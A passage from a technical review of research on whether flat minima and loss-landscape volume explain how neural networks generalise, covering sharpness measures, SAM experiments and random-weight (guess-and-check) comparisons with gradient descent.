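Their theorem that the flattest solutions generalise does not rely on this class. It requires that a two-layer network with moderate outgoing weights can produce the true labels almost exactly, and that there is almost no label noise. The approximation error and the label noise must each be smaller than about 1/√(mn) by a factor of n^ε, for some positive ε. The excess test loss of a flattest solution is then at most of order n^(−ε), or n^(−1/2) if ε is larger than a half. With ε = 0.1, halving this bound takes about a thousand times as many examples.

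Vardhan and colleagues ran experiments with 100 dimensions, 500 examples and 5,000 hidden units. They drew random hidden weights with a chosen degree of alignment to the relevant directions, and calculated the outgoing weights that fitted the data with the lowest trace. When the labels were a sum of functions of five directions, closer alignment gave a lower trace and a lower test loss. The noise was tiny, with a standard deviation of 0.0003 to 0.0006, or zero for the ReLU.

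The link was poor for ReLU networks when the labels depended on a single direction, with some solutions having a low trace but a high test loss. It disappeared when the labels depended on 50 directions through a function that a two-layer network can't approximate well. Vardhan and colleagues attribute both failures to violations of their assumptions.

### Why the results are compatible

Vardhan and colleagues attribute the difference from the XOR result to the inputs. The memorising network requires every training input to be a corner of the convex hull of the training set, the smallest convex shape that contains all the inputs. Vectors of +1 and −1 always meet this condition because they are corners of a cube. Vardhan and colleagues say that Gaussian inputs are unlikely to meet it when n = d.

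This explanation does not work as stated. Any three points in a plane that are not on one line are the corners of a triangle, and in the same way d Gaussian points in d dimensions are all corners of their convex hull. The memorising construction with a bias therefore also works for Gaussian inputs. In 100 dimensions a Gaussian input has a length of about 10, but its component along any other input's direction is typically about 1. A bias can easily make a unit active on one training example and inactive on the others and on practically every new input.

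Wen and colleagues also tested continuous inputs. They drew 100 examples from a ten-dimensional ball, labelled each one |x₁| − |x₂|, and trained with SAM. The network without a bias again generalised much better than the one with a bias.

The architecture is a better explanation. Vardhan and colleagues' main theorems concern networks without a bias, and Wen and colleagues also have a favourable result for those networks. In its general form, that result covers Gaussian inputs as well as XOR, provided that a network with weights of limited size can produce the labels exactly. Vardhan and colleagues extend their argument to networks with a bias, but only for activation functions that are non-zero for both positive and negative inputs. This rules out the ReLU, which is zero for negative inputs, a property the memorising network relies on.

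The two favourable results also differ in scope. Wen and colleagues' theorem covers all the flattest solutions of a given training set at once. Vardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their results hold with high probability for a single network, and that extending them to all the flattest solutions would require estimating how large that set is. The difference matters because training chooses the weights after the examples are known.

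With only n = d examples, a network with the lowest possible trace can be badly wrong on new inputs. Gaussian inputs are then linearly independent, so for each example there are incoming weights, with no bias, that give 1 on that example and −1 on all the others. A network with one such unit per example can fit any labels and, after rescaling, reaches the lowest possible trace, by the same calculation as for XOR. Wen and colleagues' theorem avoids this case by requiring on the order of d log d examples, which is enough to ensure that no bias-free unit is active on just one of them.

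Flatness guarantees generalisation for some combinations of data and architecture but not for others. For ReLU networks without biases, all the flattest solutions generalise if there are enough examples and the labels are suitable and noiseless. Adding a bias to the first layer removes this guarantee, even on the same data.

### Counterexamples with convex losses

The guarantee can also fail without a neural network. In *Flat Minima and Generalization*, Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2025) studied smooth convex losses using a very strict definition of flatness, which requires the loss to be zero throughout a ball around the minimum.

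In this construction, each example is a random string of zeros and ones that determines which weights affect the loss on that example. There are n training examples and 2ⁿ such weights, so with a probability of about 63 per cent or more, at least one weight affects none of the training examples. Setting this weight to 1 leaves the training loss at zero, and the loss stays at zero in a ball around that point. But the weight affects about half of all new examples, and the loss on those is high. A sharp minimum elsewhere, at the edge of a level region, has zero test loss.

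Schliserman and colleagues also constructed cases in which training methods designed to find flat minima reach poor solutions. A version of SAM that computes each gradient at the worst nearby point can converge to a flat minimum with high test loss. Standard SAM can also reach a solution with high test loss, and in another example it converges to a sharp minimum although a flat one exists. Ordinary gradient descent generalises optimally in this convex setting, given a suitable step size.

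These are worst cases, with losses and data designed to produce them. For 100 examples, the construction needs about 10³⁰ weights. It also has flat minima that generalise well. Schliserman and colleagues leave open whether there are convex problems in which every flat minimum generalises badly.

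## Image classifiers: measured sharpness against test accuracy

In an artificial task such as XOR, researchers can calculate the lowest possible sharpness and check whether every solution that reaches it generalises. They cannot do this for ordinary image classifiers, so they train many networks and test whether the sharper ones do worse on new images.

### Ranking thousands of networks

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues tested more than 40 measures that might predict the generalisation gap, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy. Their main set of 2,187 convolutional networks, trained on CIFAR-10, covered every combination of three values for each of seven settings. They stopped training each network when its cross-entropy loss, which is low when a network assigns high probability to the correct labels, reached about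 0.01. If the networks had finished with different training losses, those losses alone could have predicted much of the gap.

They scored each measure with Kendall's rank correlation. Each pair of networks counts as +1 if the network with the higher value has the larger gap and −1 if it has the smaller one, and the correlation is the average over all pairs. Sharpness measures did best overall. One measures how far the weights can move in the worst direction, relative to their size, before training error exceeds 10 per cent. It scored 0.484, so it ranked about 74 per cent of pairs correctly. A measure based on the largest singular values of the weight matrices scored −0.537, so it usually ranked pairs the wrong way round.

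Jiang and colleagues also compared networks that differed in only one setting. The table gives the average correlation for the same sharpness measure and for a ranking based on conventional wisdom about that setting (for example, that a higher learning rate improves generalisation).

| Setting that varies | Correlation using sharpness | Correlation using the setting itself |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.762 | 0.733 |
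| Batch size | 0.570 | 0.652 |
| Weight decay | 0.741 | 0.735 |
| Depth | 0.824 | 0.909 |
| Dropout | 0.148 | 0.969 |
| Layer size | 0.269 | 0.171 |
| Optimiser | 0.297 | −0.055 |

Sharpness predicted the effect of the learning rate (the optimiser's step size) well, but the learning rate alone predicted it almost as well. The learning rate may therefore affect sharpness and generalisation separately, in which case sharpness would predict the generalisation gap without causing it. To look for an effect of sharpness itself, Jiang and colleagues calculated how much information it gives about the gap once up to two of the settings are known. In the least favourable case, knowing which of two networks was sharper removed about 5 per cent of the uncertainty about which had the larger gap. The norm-based measures did worse. Because the test accounts for at most two settings at a time, at least five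 others could still confound the result.

An average over many networks can also hide failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested 24 measures, derived from those of Jiang and colleagues, on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Every measure had at least one experimental setting in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change. Some were reliable in 90 per cent of settings on SVHN, but none was reliable across both datasets.

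### Lowering sharpness through training

Another approach is to lower the sharpness deliberately and see whether accuracy rises. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) introduced SAM for this purpose in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*. Ideally, SAM would minimise the highest loss within a distance ρ of the weights w, which is max L(w + ε) over all ε of length at most ρ. Near a minimum this is about L(w) + ½ρ²λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. With ρ = 0.05 and λ = 100, the second term is 0.125. Finding the exact maximum at every step would be slow, so SAM approximates it with the single uphill step of length ρ described earlier.

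SAM improves accuracy. Foret and colleagues reported gains on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and robustness to wrong labels that matched methods designed for that purpose. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a widely used convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and averaged the results over ten runs. SAM raised test accuracy from 72.0 to 79.4 per cent without augmentation (random crops and flips of the images) and from 88.6 to 90.8 per cent with it. With half the batch size and ten times the learning rate, ordinary training did better and SAM added less, raising accuracy from 85.0 to 86.8 per cent.

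These gains do not show that flatness causes better generalisation, because SAM changes the whole course of training and not only the final sharpness. Cases where sharpness falls but accuracy does not rise are easier to interpret, because they show that lower sharpness is not enough to improve accuracy.

In *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton found several cases where sharpness fell without a matching gain in test accuracy. They trained VGG-11, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 until it reached 99 per cent training accuracy. With batches of 100 images, raising the learning rate lowered the largest Hessian eigenvalue and raised test accuracy, as the flat-minima account predicts. With batches of 5,000, raising the learning rate still lowered the eigenvalue, which stayed close to 2 divided by the learning rate, but test accuracy levelled off.

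SAM behaved in the same way. Increasing ρ lowered the largest eigenvalue at both batch sizes, but it improved accuracy only with small batches. With large batches and a learning rate of 0.005, accuracy fell slightly. Kaur and colleagues also lowered the eigenvalue without affecting accuracy by raising the batch size and learning rate together. Very heavy dropout, which switches off random units during training, lowered both the eigenvalue and accuracy. In the large-batch setting, batch normalisation improved accuracy at high learning rates without lowering the eigenvalue. Kaur and colleagues note that these results may not hold for other measures of sharpness, such as the trace.

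### Larger models and the learning rate

Rescaling can change the largest eigenvalue but not adaptive sharpness. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested adaptive sharpness on a wide range of models and found no strong correlation with test error. They also did not find a weaker pattern in which the flattest models generalise well even if some sharp ones do too.

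The first group contained 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors between 21.8 and 37.2 per cent. The correlation between adaptive sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative, depending on the version of the measure. A negative correlation means flatter models tend to make more errors. The second group contained 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on captioned images, nearly all of them fine-tuned on ImageNet. Sharpness did not identify the best models on ordinary ImageNet images, and flatter models did consistently worse on sketches and other unusual versions of the same classes. In 50 fine-tuned copies of the language model BERT, the correlation never exceeded 0.04.

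Many of these models had not fitted their training data fully, so their measured sharpness could reflect the slope of the loss as well as its curvature. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore trained 200 ResNet-18 networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10, and kept only those with a training error of at most 1 per cent. Among ResNets trained with the same augmentation, sharper networks had higher test error. But across all the ResNets, the correlation was only 0.30 for one version of adaptive sharpness and −0.36 for another. Across the transformers, it was −0.68 for one version, and networks with the same test error could differ tenfold in sharpness.

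The learning rate explains much of this. In both kinds of network, a higher learning rate led to lower adaptive sharpness, so the sign of the correlation depends on whether a higher learning rate also helps the network generalise. It often does when ResNets start from random weights, and flatter networks then do better. When CLIP is fine-tuned, a higher learning rate does more damage to the pretrained features, so flatter networks do worse on unusual images. Andriushchenko and colleagues add that batch size, momentum and weight decay change the amount of noise in SGD in much the same way. A study that varies all of them may therefore be repeating one comparison several times.

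The best measure also depends on the data. Andriushchenko and colleagues show this with a linear model whose coefficients β are products of pairs of weights. For suitably scaled changes to the weights, average adaptive sharpness is the sum of the absolute values of β, while worst-case adaptive sharpness is the largest absolute value. For the coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0), the sum and the largest value are both 1. For (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the sum is 2 and the largest value is 0.5. The average measure ranks the first solution as flatter, while the worst-case measure ranks the second as flatter. If only a few inputs matter, the average measure is the better guide. In 200 models trained on such a task, its correlation with test loss was about 0.8.

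More recent work reports better results with new measures. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) reports a strong correlation between an entropy-based measure and the generalisation gap, for ResNets and a vision transformer. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) found a consistent correlation within several convolutional architectures. It also reports that sharper networks had lower final accuracy after transfer learning, with a rank correlation of −0.68. However, those networks differed in learning rate and in which layers were frozen, so the training method may again explain both the sharpness and the accuracy.

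*Flatness After All?* (Shoham and Mor-Yosef, 2025) gives a theoretical justification for its measure, which roughly counts the directions with appreciable curvature. For large samples, the measure equals the expected generalisation gap if the network's confidence matches its accuracy and its errors and confidence are unrelated to the derivatives of its output. For other networks, the measure is unreliable if they are too overconfident, as image classifiers often are.

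### Sharper networks that generalise better

Mason-Williams and colleagues argue that sharpness reflects the complexity of the learned function, such as how tight or irregular its class boundaries are, and that a difficult task may therefore need a sharp solution. They tested this on small networks trained to separate two concentric circles of points. As they moved the circles closer together, the solutions became sharper as measured by the Fisher–Rao norm and relative flatness, both of which increase with sharpness. Every network still classified all the test points correctly, so a sharper solution need not generalise worse.

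They then trained ResNet-18, VGG-19 and vision transformers on three image datasets, with and without weight decay, augmentation and SAM. In each comparison, the networks started from the same weights and were trained on the data in the same order. The table shows the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over ten runs. The training accuracies are calculated from the test accuracies and the generalisation gaps.

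| Training | Test accuracy | Training accuracy | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 72.0% | 100% | 0.032 | 34.6 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 100% | 0.065 | 59.8 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 100% | 0.107 | 75.1 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2% | 100% | 0.127 | 88.8 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 99.0% | 3.94 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 97.7% | 5.57 | 4,971 |

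The most accurate networks were also by far the sharpest. They were more robust to corrupted images, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. The two sharpness measures hardly changed when computed on the original training images instead of the augmented ones. On TinyImageNet, however, where the networks started from pretrained weights, SAM raised accuracy from 50.3 to 53.7 per cent and lowered the Fisher–Rao norm from 0.479 to 0.427.

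These values are hard to interpret as complexity because the networks had not all reached the same loss. Each trained for 100 passes through the data, regardless of how well it had fitted the data by then. Under cross-entropy, curvature shrinks as a network becomes more confident, even when its predicted classes stay the same.

Suppose a two-class classifier has a single weight w and a single feature f, and assigns the correct class a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−m)), where m = wf. Its relative flatness, which is its curvature times the squared weight, equals m² times the product of the two class probabilities. Lower values mean a flatter minimum. At m = 5, the loss is 0.0067 and relative flatness is 0.17. Doubling the weight gives m = 10, which lowers the loss to 0.000045 and relative flatness to 0.0045. The second classifier looks about 37 times as flat, although it puts every input in the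 same class as the first.

This could account for much of the table. Augmentation gives the network new versions of the images on every pass, so its training loss falls more slowly. Weight decay limits the size of the weights, and so limits the network's confidence. On CIFAR-100, weight decay nearly tripled the Fisher–Rao norm but lowered test accuracy from 53.0 to 52.1 per cent. It also more than halved the average gap between confidence and accuracy, as one would expect if it made the network less overconfident.

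Mason-Williams and colleagues also varied the radius ρ in SAM. The network with the best test accuracy, 83.5 per cent, used a radius of 0.25. It had a Fisher–Rao norm of 8.7 and a training accuracy of about 93 per cent. At a radius of 0.5, the norm rose to 14.8 and training accuracy was about 65 per cent. These networks were far from fitting all their training data, so their high norms are weak evidence about the sharpness of minima.

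In a further experiment, Mason-Williams and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with increasing shares of random labels, and the final training loss stayed nearly constant, between 0.00010 and 0.00011. The Fisher–Rao norm rose from 0.031 to 283, but they measured it using the original labels. The network trained on fully random labels gets most of those wrong, so its weights are not at a minimum of the loss on the original labels. Relative flatness avoids this problem because, under cross-entropy, the curvature of the last layer depends on the predicted probabilities, not the labels. Relative flatness rose only from 33.7 to 47.1. If it measured complexity, a network that had memorised 50,000 random labels would be far simpler than one trained on augmented images, which had a value of 2,903.

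Their other evidence comes from networks trained to approximate standard mathematical functions of two inputs. Networks trained on functions with sharper minima tended to be sharper themselves, even at the same training loss. However, a function's curvature describes how its value changes with its inputs, whereas a network's sharpness describes how its loss changes with its weights. The functions also differ greatly in scale. In one comparison, all the networks had a target loss of 300. The network for the simplest function, x² + y², could meet that target without learning anything, because always returning zero would give a loss of only about 93.

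In some of the study's own results, flatter networks generalised better. Four combinations of batch size and learning rate, all without regularisation, gave relative flatness values of 34.6, 27.9, 16.6 and 8.8 (lower is flatter) and test accuracies of 72.0, 76.7, 83.8 and 85.0 per cent respectively. The relationship reverses across different kinds of regularisation. Mason-Williams and colleagues describe this as an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. They also acknowledge that the causal relation between training method, learned function and sharpness remains unresolved.

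### Solutions learned from more data

Fan and colleagues found that the relation also reverses when the amount of training data varies. They measured a basin's width by moving a network's weights in 500 random directions, recording how far the weights could move before the training loss exceeded 0.1, and estimating the basin's volume from these distances. They scaled the directions to the size of the weights to reduce the effect of rescaling.

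A small network trained on 60 MNIST digits reached 67.5 per cent test accuracy, while the same network trained on all 60,000 digits reached 97.7 per cent. Fan and colleagues measured the size of the basin around each trained network, using the loss on the 60 digits alone. The network trained on all the data also fitted these digits, but its basin was much smaller. Its loss may have started closer to the limit that defined the basin's edge, since it had not trained on the 60 digits alone, but the ranking was the same for other limits.

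The best solution on that loss surface was therefore not the widest, but a search for sharp minima would not find it, because most sharp minima generalise badly. When Fan and colleagues added wrong labels to the training set, the resulting networks generalised badly and had noticeably smaller basins, even when those labels made up only about 3 per cent of the set. Adding correct labels also led to sharper solutions, but these generalised better, so we cannot distinguish the two cases by sharpness alone.

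With the dataset fixed, SAM led to larger basins and modestly higher test accuracy than ordinary training, as the flat-minima account predicts. Fan and colleagues conclude that more data helps in a different way from seeking flat minima.

### Whether flatness is necessary

*Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (Han, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) claims that relative flatness, measured between the last layer of features and the output, is necessary for generalisation. A single network that generalises well but is sharp by this measure would refute the claim. Flat networks that fail to generalise, such as the one that memorises the XOR task, are compatible with it.

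Han and colleagues began with grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and only much later starts to generalise. In a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic, relative flatness stayed high while the network memorised and fell sharply when test accuracy began to rise. Neural collapse, in which the features of each class gather around a single point, began earlier. When the researchers prevented neural collapse in an image classifier, test accuracy did not fall.

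To test whether flatness was more than a side effect, they subtracted a multiple of relative flatness from the training loss, so that training favoured sharp solutions. On CIFAR-10, a residual network trained this way reached about 60 per cent accuracy on held-out images, compared with about 78 per cent without the extra term. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a vision transformer reached about 38 per cent instead of 43. In other runs, they removed the extra term partway through and applied standard regularisation. On CIFAR-10, accuracy recovered and relative flatness fell from 2,210 to 1.9.

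This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because Han and colleagues changed the training objective and accuracy fell. But an accuracy of 60 per cent is far above the 10 per cent expected by chance, so the experiment shows at most that flatness is needed for the best accuracy. The extra term also works against fitting the data, because it raises relative flatness, which is very low when predictions are confident, as in the example with one weight. Han and colleagues acknowledge this conflict with cross-entropy, and it could account for some of the lost accuracy.

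The same property also weakens the claim of necessity. Han and colleagues prove that, under full neural collapse, relative flatness falls exponentially towards zero as the last layer's weights grow. This growth makes predictions more confident without changing which class is most likely. The augmented networks of Mason-Williams and colleagues also appear to be a counterexample, since they reached about 90 per cent test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with relative flatness values of 2,903 and 4,971. These values are only roughly comparable with Han and colleagues' 2,210 because the architectures and methods of calculation differed.

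Han and colleagues make a weaker claim in their text than in their title, calling relative flatness "potentially necessary" for generalisation. Their theory depends on the conditions that Petzka and colleagues had set for relative flatness. Han and colleagues note that encouraging flatness does not improve generalisation much, perhaps because SGD already finds solutions that are flat enough.

Fan and colleagues observed the opposite trend during grokking. In a simpler network that also learned modular arithmetic, the basin's volume shrank steadily while training loss barely changed and test accuracy rose. Han and colleagues measured relative flatness only in the last layer, while basin volume depends on all the weights, so a network could become flatter by one measure and sharper by the other during the same training run.

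## Drawing weights at random: how much generalisation needs gradient descent

The comparisons of image classifiers tested different training methods, but all of them used gradients. Guess-and-check instead draws all of a network's weights at random, and redraws them all until the network classifies every training example correctly.

This procedure isolates the optimiser's effect on generalisation. If random weights that fit the data generalise as well as trained ones, the architecture and the data must account for generalisation, rather than gradient descent. If they generalise worse, the difference measures what gradient descent adds. The volume hypothesis predicts that they will generalise as well, because it holds that most of the weight space that fits the data also generalises. Wide basins are easier to hit at random, but the hypothesis is about the total volume of good solutions, and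 Fan and colleagues note that many small basins can add up to a large volume.

### Counting the guesses

Suppose one random draw gives the true function with probability p. The search then takes at most 1/p draws on average, since the true function always fits the training data. The draws do not depend on the training examples, so we could make them all in advance and use the examples only to pick the first one that fits. Guess-and-check therefore in effect chooses among about 1/p functions, however many weights the network has.

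Suppose p is one in a million. A function that is wrong on at least 10 per cent of inputs fits 200 random examples with probability at most 0.9²⁰⁰, or about one in 1.4 billion. Among a million such functions, the expected number that fit is below 0.001, so the search almost certainly returns a function that is wrong on fewer than 10 per cent of inputs.

*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) turns this argument into a theorem that accounts for the random number of draws the search takes. With probability at least 1 − δ, the test error is below ε if the number of examples exceeds (ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ))/ε. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 249 examples for p = 10⁻⁶ and only 387 for p = 10⁻¹², because the bound grows with the logarithm of 1/p.

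They also explain why p can be larger than the size of the network suggests. Take a network with 30 inputs, 500 hidden units and no biases, where each weight can take one of 16 values, including zero. Suppose a network with four hidden units could have produced the labels. The large network computes the same function if four of its units copy those of the small network and the other 496 have outgoing weights of zero. The incoming weights of those 496 units can be anything. Only 620 of the 15,500 weights therefore need specific values, so p is at least 16⁻⁶²⁰. The theorem then requires about 17,000 examples at ε = 0.1, compared with about 430,000 if all 15,500 weights needed specific values.

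A search with odds of 16⁻⁶²⁰ would never finish in practice. The theorem limits how many examples guess-and-check needs, but not how many draws it needs. It is also useful only where a small network can produce the true labels, which is hard to establish for natural images.

### The dispute over small image sets

A function that assigns each example to one of two classes at random has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of fitting 32 examples. Direct tests of guess-and-check have therefore used very small training sets.

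In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) ran such tests on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, using versions of LeNet, a small convolutional network. They drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. Among networks with similar loss, adjusted for the scale of the weights, guess-and-check and SGD reached similar test accuracy. The researchers concluded that generalisation comes mostly from the architecture and that the bias of SGD is secondary.

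Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this parity to the starting weights. With each method, they produced 2,000 networks that fitted the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With weights between −1 and 1, SGD averaged 83.6 per cent on test images and guess-and-check 82.8 per cent. With standard initialisation, which scales the weights to the size of each layer, SGD reached 96.3 per cent. Guess-and-check did not improve, because rescaling a ReLU layer leaves the predicted classes unchanged.

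Large starting weights limit SGD because they produce large outputs. Once every training image is on the correct side of the class boundary, the loss and its gradient are close to zero, so SGD almost stops even though some images still lie very near the boundary.

Peleg and Hein's second objection is that Chiang and colleagues adjusted the loss by dividing a network's output by the product of the norms of its weight matrices, which is a poor basis for comparing networks with different layer sizes. Peleg and Hein instead divided the output by the steepest response to a change in the input that they found on any training or test image. The result roughly measures an image's distance from the class boundary. At a fixed loss, larger layers improved guess-and-check under the first adjustment but made it worse under the second. The average accuracy over all networks that fit the training data,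 which needs no adjustment, hardly changed with layer size.

Peleg and Hein also ran SGD starting from networks found by guess-and-check. These networks already fitted all the training images, yet SGD improved the test accuracy of almost every one. So solutions as good as those SGD reaches must occupy a small part of the volume of weight space that fits the data.

These results still leave a large role for the architecture. Chance is 50 per cent with two classes, so random fitting weights supplied about 33 of the 46 points by which well-initialised SGD beat chance. The optimiser looks more important when measured by errors, because it cut the error rate from 17.2 to 3.7 per cent. Digits 0 and 7 are also easy to tell apart, so the split between architecture and optimiser could differ on harder tasks.

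Larger layers improved SGD in LeNet, a fully connected network and a small residual network, but had little effect on guess-and-check. Extra layers made guess-and-check worse and either hurt SGD or left it unchanged. Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of layer size to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture, at least for training sets of up to 32 images. They do not claim that depth is harmful when data is plentiful.

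### A case where gradient descent is provably better

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of layer size and depth in matrix factorisation, a common simplified model of a neural network. The task is to recover an unknown matrix from fewer measurements than it has entries, where each measurement is a weighted sum of the entries. The unknown matrix has low rank, so all its rows are combinations of a few rows. The learner's guess is a product of several matrices, which act as layers, and the inner dimension of the product is the layer size.

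Suppose a 2 × 2 matrix of rank 1 has 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 at the bottom left. The bottom row must be a multiple of the top row, so the missing entry is 6. With a layer size of 1, every product has rank 1, so any random draw that matches the three known entries also matches the fourth. With a very large layer size, each entry is a sum of many random terms. By the central limit theorem, the four entries then behave like independent normal variables, so a match on three of them gives no information about the fourth.

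Alexander and colleagues prove a general version of this for layers large enough to represent a matrix of any rank. As layer size grows, guess-and-check does no better on new measurements than a single random draw that ignores the data. Earlier work had proved that, in a two-layer linear case, gradient descent from small starting weights recovers the matrix if the measurements are suitable. Together, these results show that gradient descent can be necessary for good generalisation.

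Depth has the opposite effect. Each random matrix in a product stretches some directions more than others, and these differences compound until the product is close to rank 1. So if the true matrix has rank 1, nearly every draw that fits the measurements is close to it. The probability of failure falls in proportion to 1/d, where d is the number of matrices.

In experiments on 5 × 5 matrices with 15 measurements, guess-and-check generalised worse with larger layers and better with more layers, as the theorems predict. Gradient descent generalised well throughout, although less well with one of the three activation functions, a variant of the ReLU.

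The assumptions limit how far these results apply to image classifiers. The theorem on layer size excludes the ReLU, since it requires an activation function that changes sign with its input. It also fixes in advance how closely a draw must fit the data, and a stricter requirement might restore generalisation. The theorem on depth covers only linear networks with normalised weights and a true matrix of rank 1, the kind of matrix that deep products favour. Peleg and Hein's deeper networks had no such advantage, and random draws of their weights fitted the training data less often than draws for shallow networks did.

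### Estimating volumes with the Wang–Landau algorithm

Guess-and-check is infeasible with ten classes and hundreds of examples, so Pakman and colleagues estimated how many weight settings reach each level of accuracy. Every weight in their networks is either +1 or −1, so a volume is a number of settings. Their base network has 75,958 weights in a convolutional layer and two fully connected layers. A second network adds another convolutional layer, and a third has 128 units instead of 64 in its first fully connected layer. The training sets contained 30, 300 or 600 images from MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images.

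Among the weight settings that classify all the training images correctly, one test score is the most common. The number of settings falls steeply above and below that score, so drawing weights at random until they fit all the training images would almost always give a test score close to it.

The Wang–Landau algorithm, which comes from statistical physics, estimates g by a random walk through the weight settings:

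1. Set the estimate of g to 1 and the number of visits to 0 for every pair (A, Q). Set a correction factor f to e, about 2.718.
2. Flip the signs of a few random weights, typically three to nine, and compute the new pair (A′, Q′).
3. Accept the change with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or always if this ratio is above 1. Otherwise keep the old weights.
4. Multiply the estimate of g for the current pair by f, and add one to its visits.
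5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until all pairs have had a similar number of visits. Then reset the visits to 0, replace f with its square root, and continue. Stop when ln f is at most 2⁻¹⁷.

If one pair has a thousand times as many settings as another, an ordinary random walk would visit the first pair a thousand times as often. Once its estimate is also a thousand times as high, the rule in step 3 cancels the difference, and the walk visits both pairs equally often. Equal visits therefore indicate that the estimates have the right ratios. Reducing f makes the later corrections finer.

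To make the computation feasible, Pakman and colleagues considered only settings with at most five training errors and a test accuracy within a ten-point range around the peak. They divided this range among several walks, which exchanged settings where their parts of the range overlapped. The longest run took 645 hours.

They compared the peak with networks trained using Adam and BinaryConnect, a gradient method for binary weights. Each group of three numbers in the table is for 30, 300 and 600 training images. The leads are in percentage points of test accuracy.

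| Data and network | Accuracy of random fitting weights (%) | Lead of full-batch training | Lead of small-batch training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5, 66.6, 75.0 | 30.2, 16.6, 13.5 | 27.4, 11.7, 6.7 |
| MNIST, extra layer | 29.5, 70.5, 72.9 | 25.7, 8.3, 12.6 | 16.7, 6.5, 7.1 |
| MNIST, larger layer | 30.9, 68.7, 77.1 | 28.6, 15.4, 11.9 | 27.1, 14.9, 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7, 62.1, 67.3 | 27.1, 14.4, 9.1 | 24.6, 7.3, 8.4 |
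| Fashion-MNIST, extra layer | 32.4, 61.5, 65.6 | 21.2, 11.3, 5.4 | 17.5, 6.1, 6.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, larger layer | 33.4, 62.0, 68.1 | 27.8, 15.5, 11.5 | 25.6, 14.9, 11.7 |

The lead of gradient training shrank sharply between 30 and 300 images in every row, but the trend from 300 to 600 was less regular. With full batches, the lead grew from 8.3 to 12.6 points for the MNIST network with an extra layer. With small batches, it grew in three of the six rows. Some of these reversals may be noise, since accuracy often varied by several points between repeated training runs. At 600 images, gradient training was still ahead everywhere, by at least 5.4 points.

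A lead in percentage points can also shrink because both methods are making fewer errors. For the base network on MNIST, random fitting weights made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch training with 30 images, and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The evidence that random weights are catching up is therefore stronger on Fashion-MNIST.

Full-batch training beat small-batch training in 16 of the 18 comparisons, so the noise of small batches can't explain why gradient training did better than random choice here. Keskar and colleagues had argued that this noise steers training towards wide minima.

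Pakman and colleagues also found that the peak in the counts narrowed as the training set grew. With few images, the solutions that fit vary widely in test accuracy, and gradient training reaches unusually good ones. The solutions become more alike as images are added. These networks are small and have binary weights, so the size of the remaining gap may not carry over to ordinary networks.

### Results that favour random weights

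Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, reached a conclusion closer to the volume hypothesis. They used simulation methods from molecular physics to estimate entropy, the logarithm of the volume of weight space, at each combination of training loss and test performance. In four tasks, the settings with the highest entropy at a low training loss generally performed better on test data than networks trained with SGD and similar methods. An earlier paper, *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022), had found the same in a simpler network. It also found that the test accuracy of typical weights that fit the training data rose with network depth.

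Pakman and colleagues propose that these results differ from Peleg and Hein's because of the amount of data, since Peleg and Hein used at most 32 examples and Yang and colleagues used larger samples. Pakman and colleagues' own experiments only partly support this, because random weights still did worse than gradient training in every network at 600 images.

Layer size probably matters too. Yang and colleagues found that high-entropy weights had a greater advantage with smaller layers, and in one of their tasks the advantage disappeared once the layers were large enough. This is consistent with the theorem on matrix factorisation and with Peleg and Hein's finding that larger layers help SGD but not guess-and-check. The results for binary networks are less consistent with this pattern. Doubling the layer increased the lead of small-batch training in five of six cases, but it reduced the lead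 of full-batch training on MNIST and increased it on Fashion-MNIST.

Gradient descent can also do worse than a typical draw. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (2025) applies the entropy method to grokking and compares the memorising phase to a liquid that cools too fast and sets as a glass. On this account, the optimiser lowers the loss so quickly that the weights get stuck at a solution that generalises poorly, even though solutions that generalise better occupy more volume.

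### Random networks favour simple functions

Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2019) found in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* that random weights produce some functions many orders of magnitude more often than others, and that the frequent ones are simple. Random weights could not generalise as well as they do if they produced all functions equally often. Teney and colleagues (2024) likewise found in *Neural Redshift* that most of an untrained network's weight space gives functions of a characteristic complexity, which is often low.

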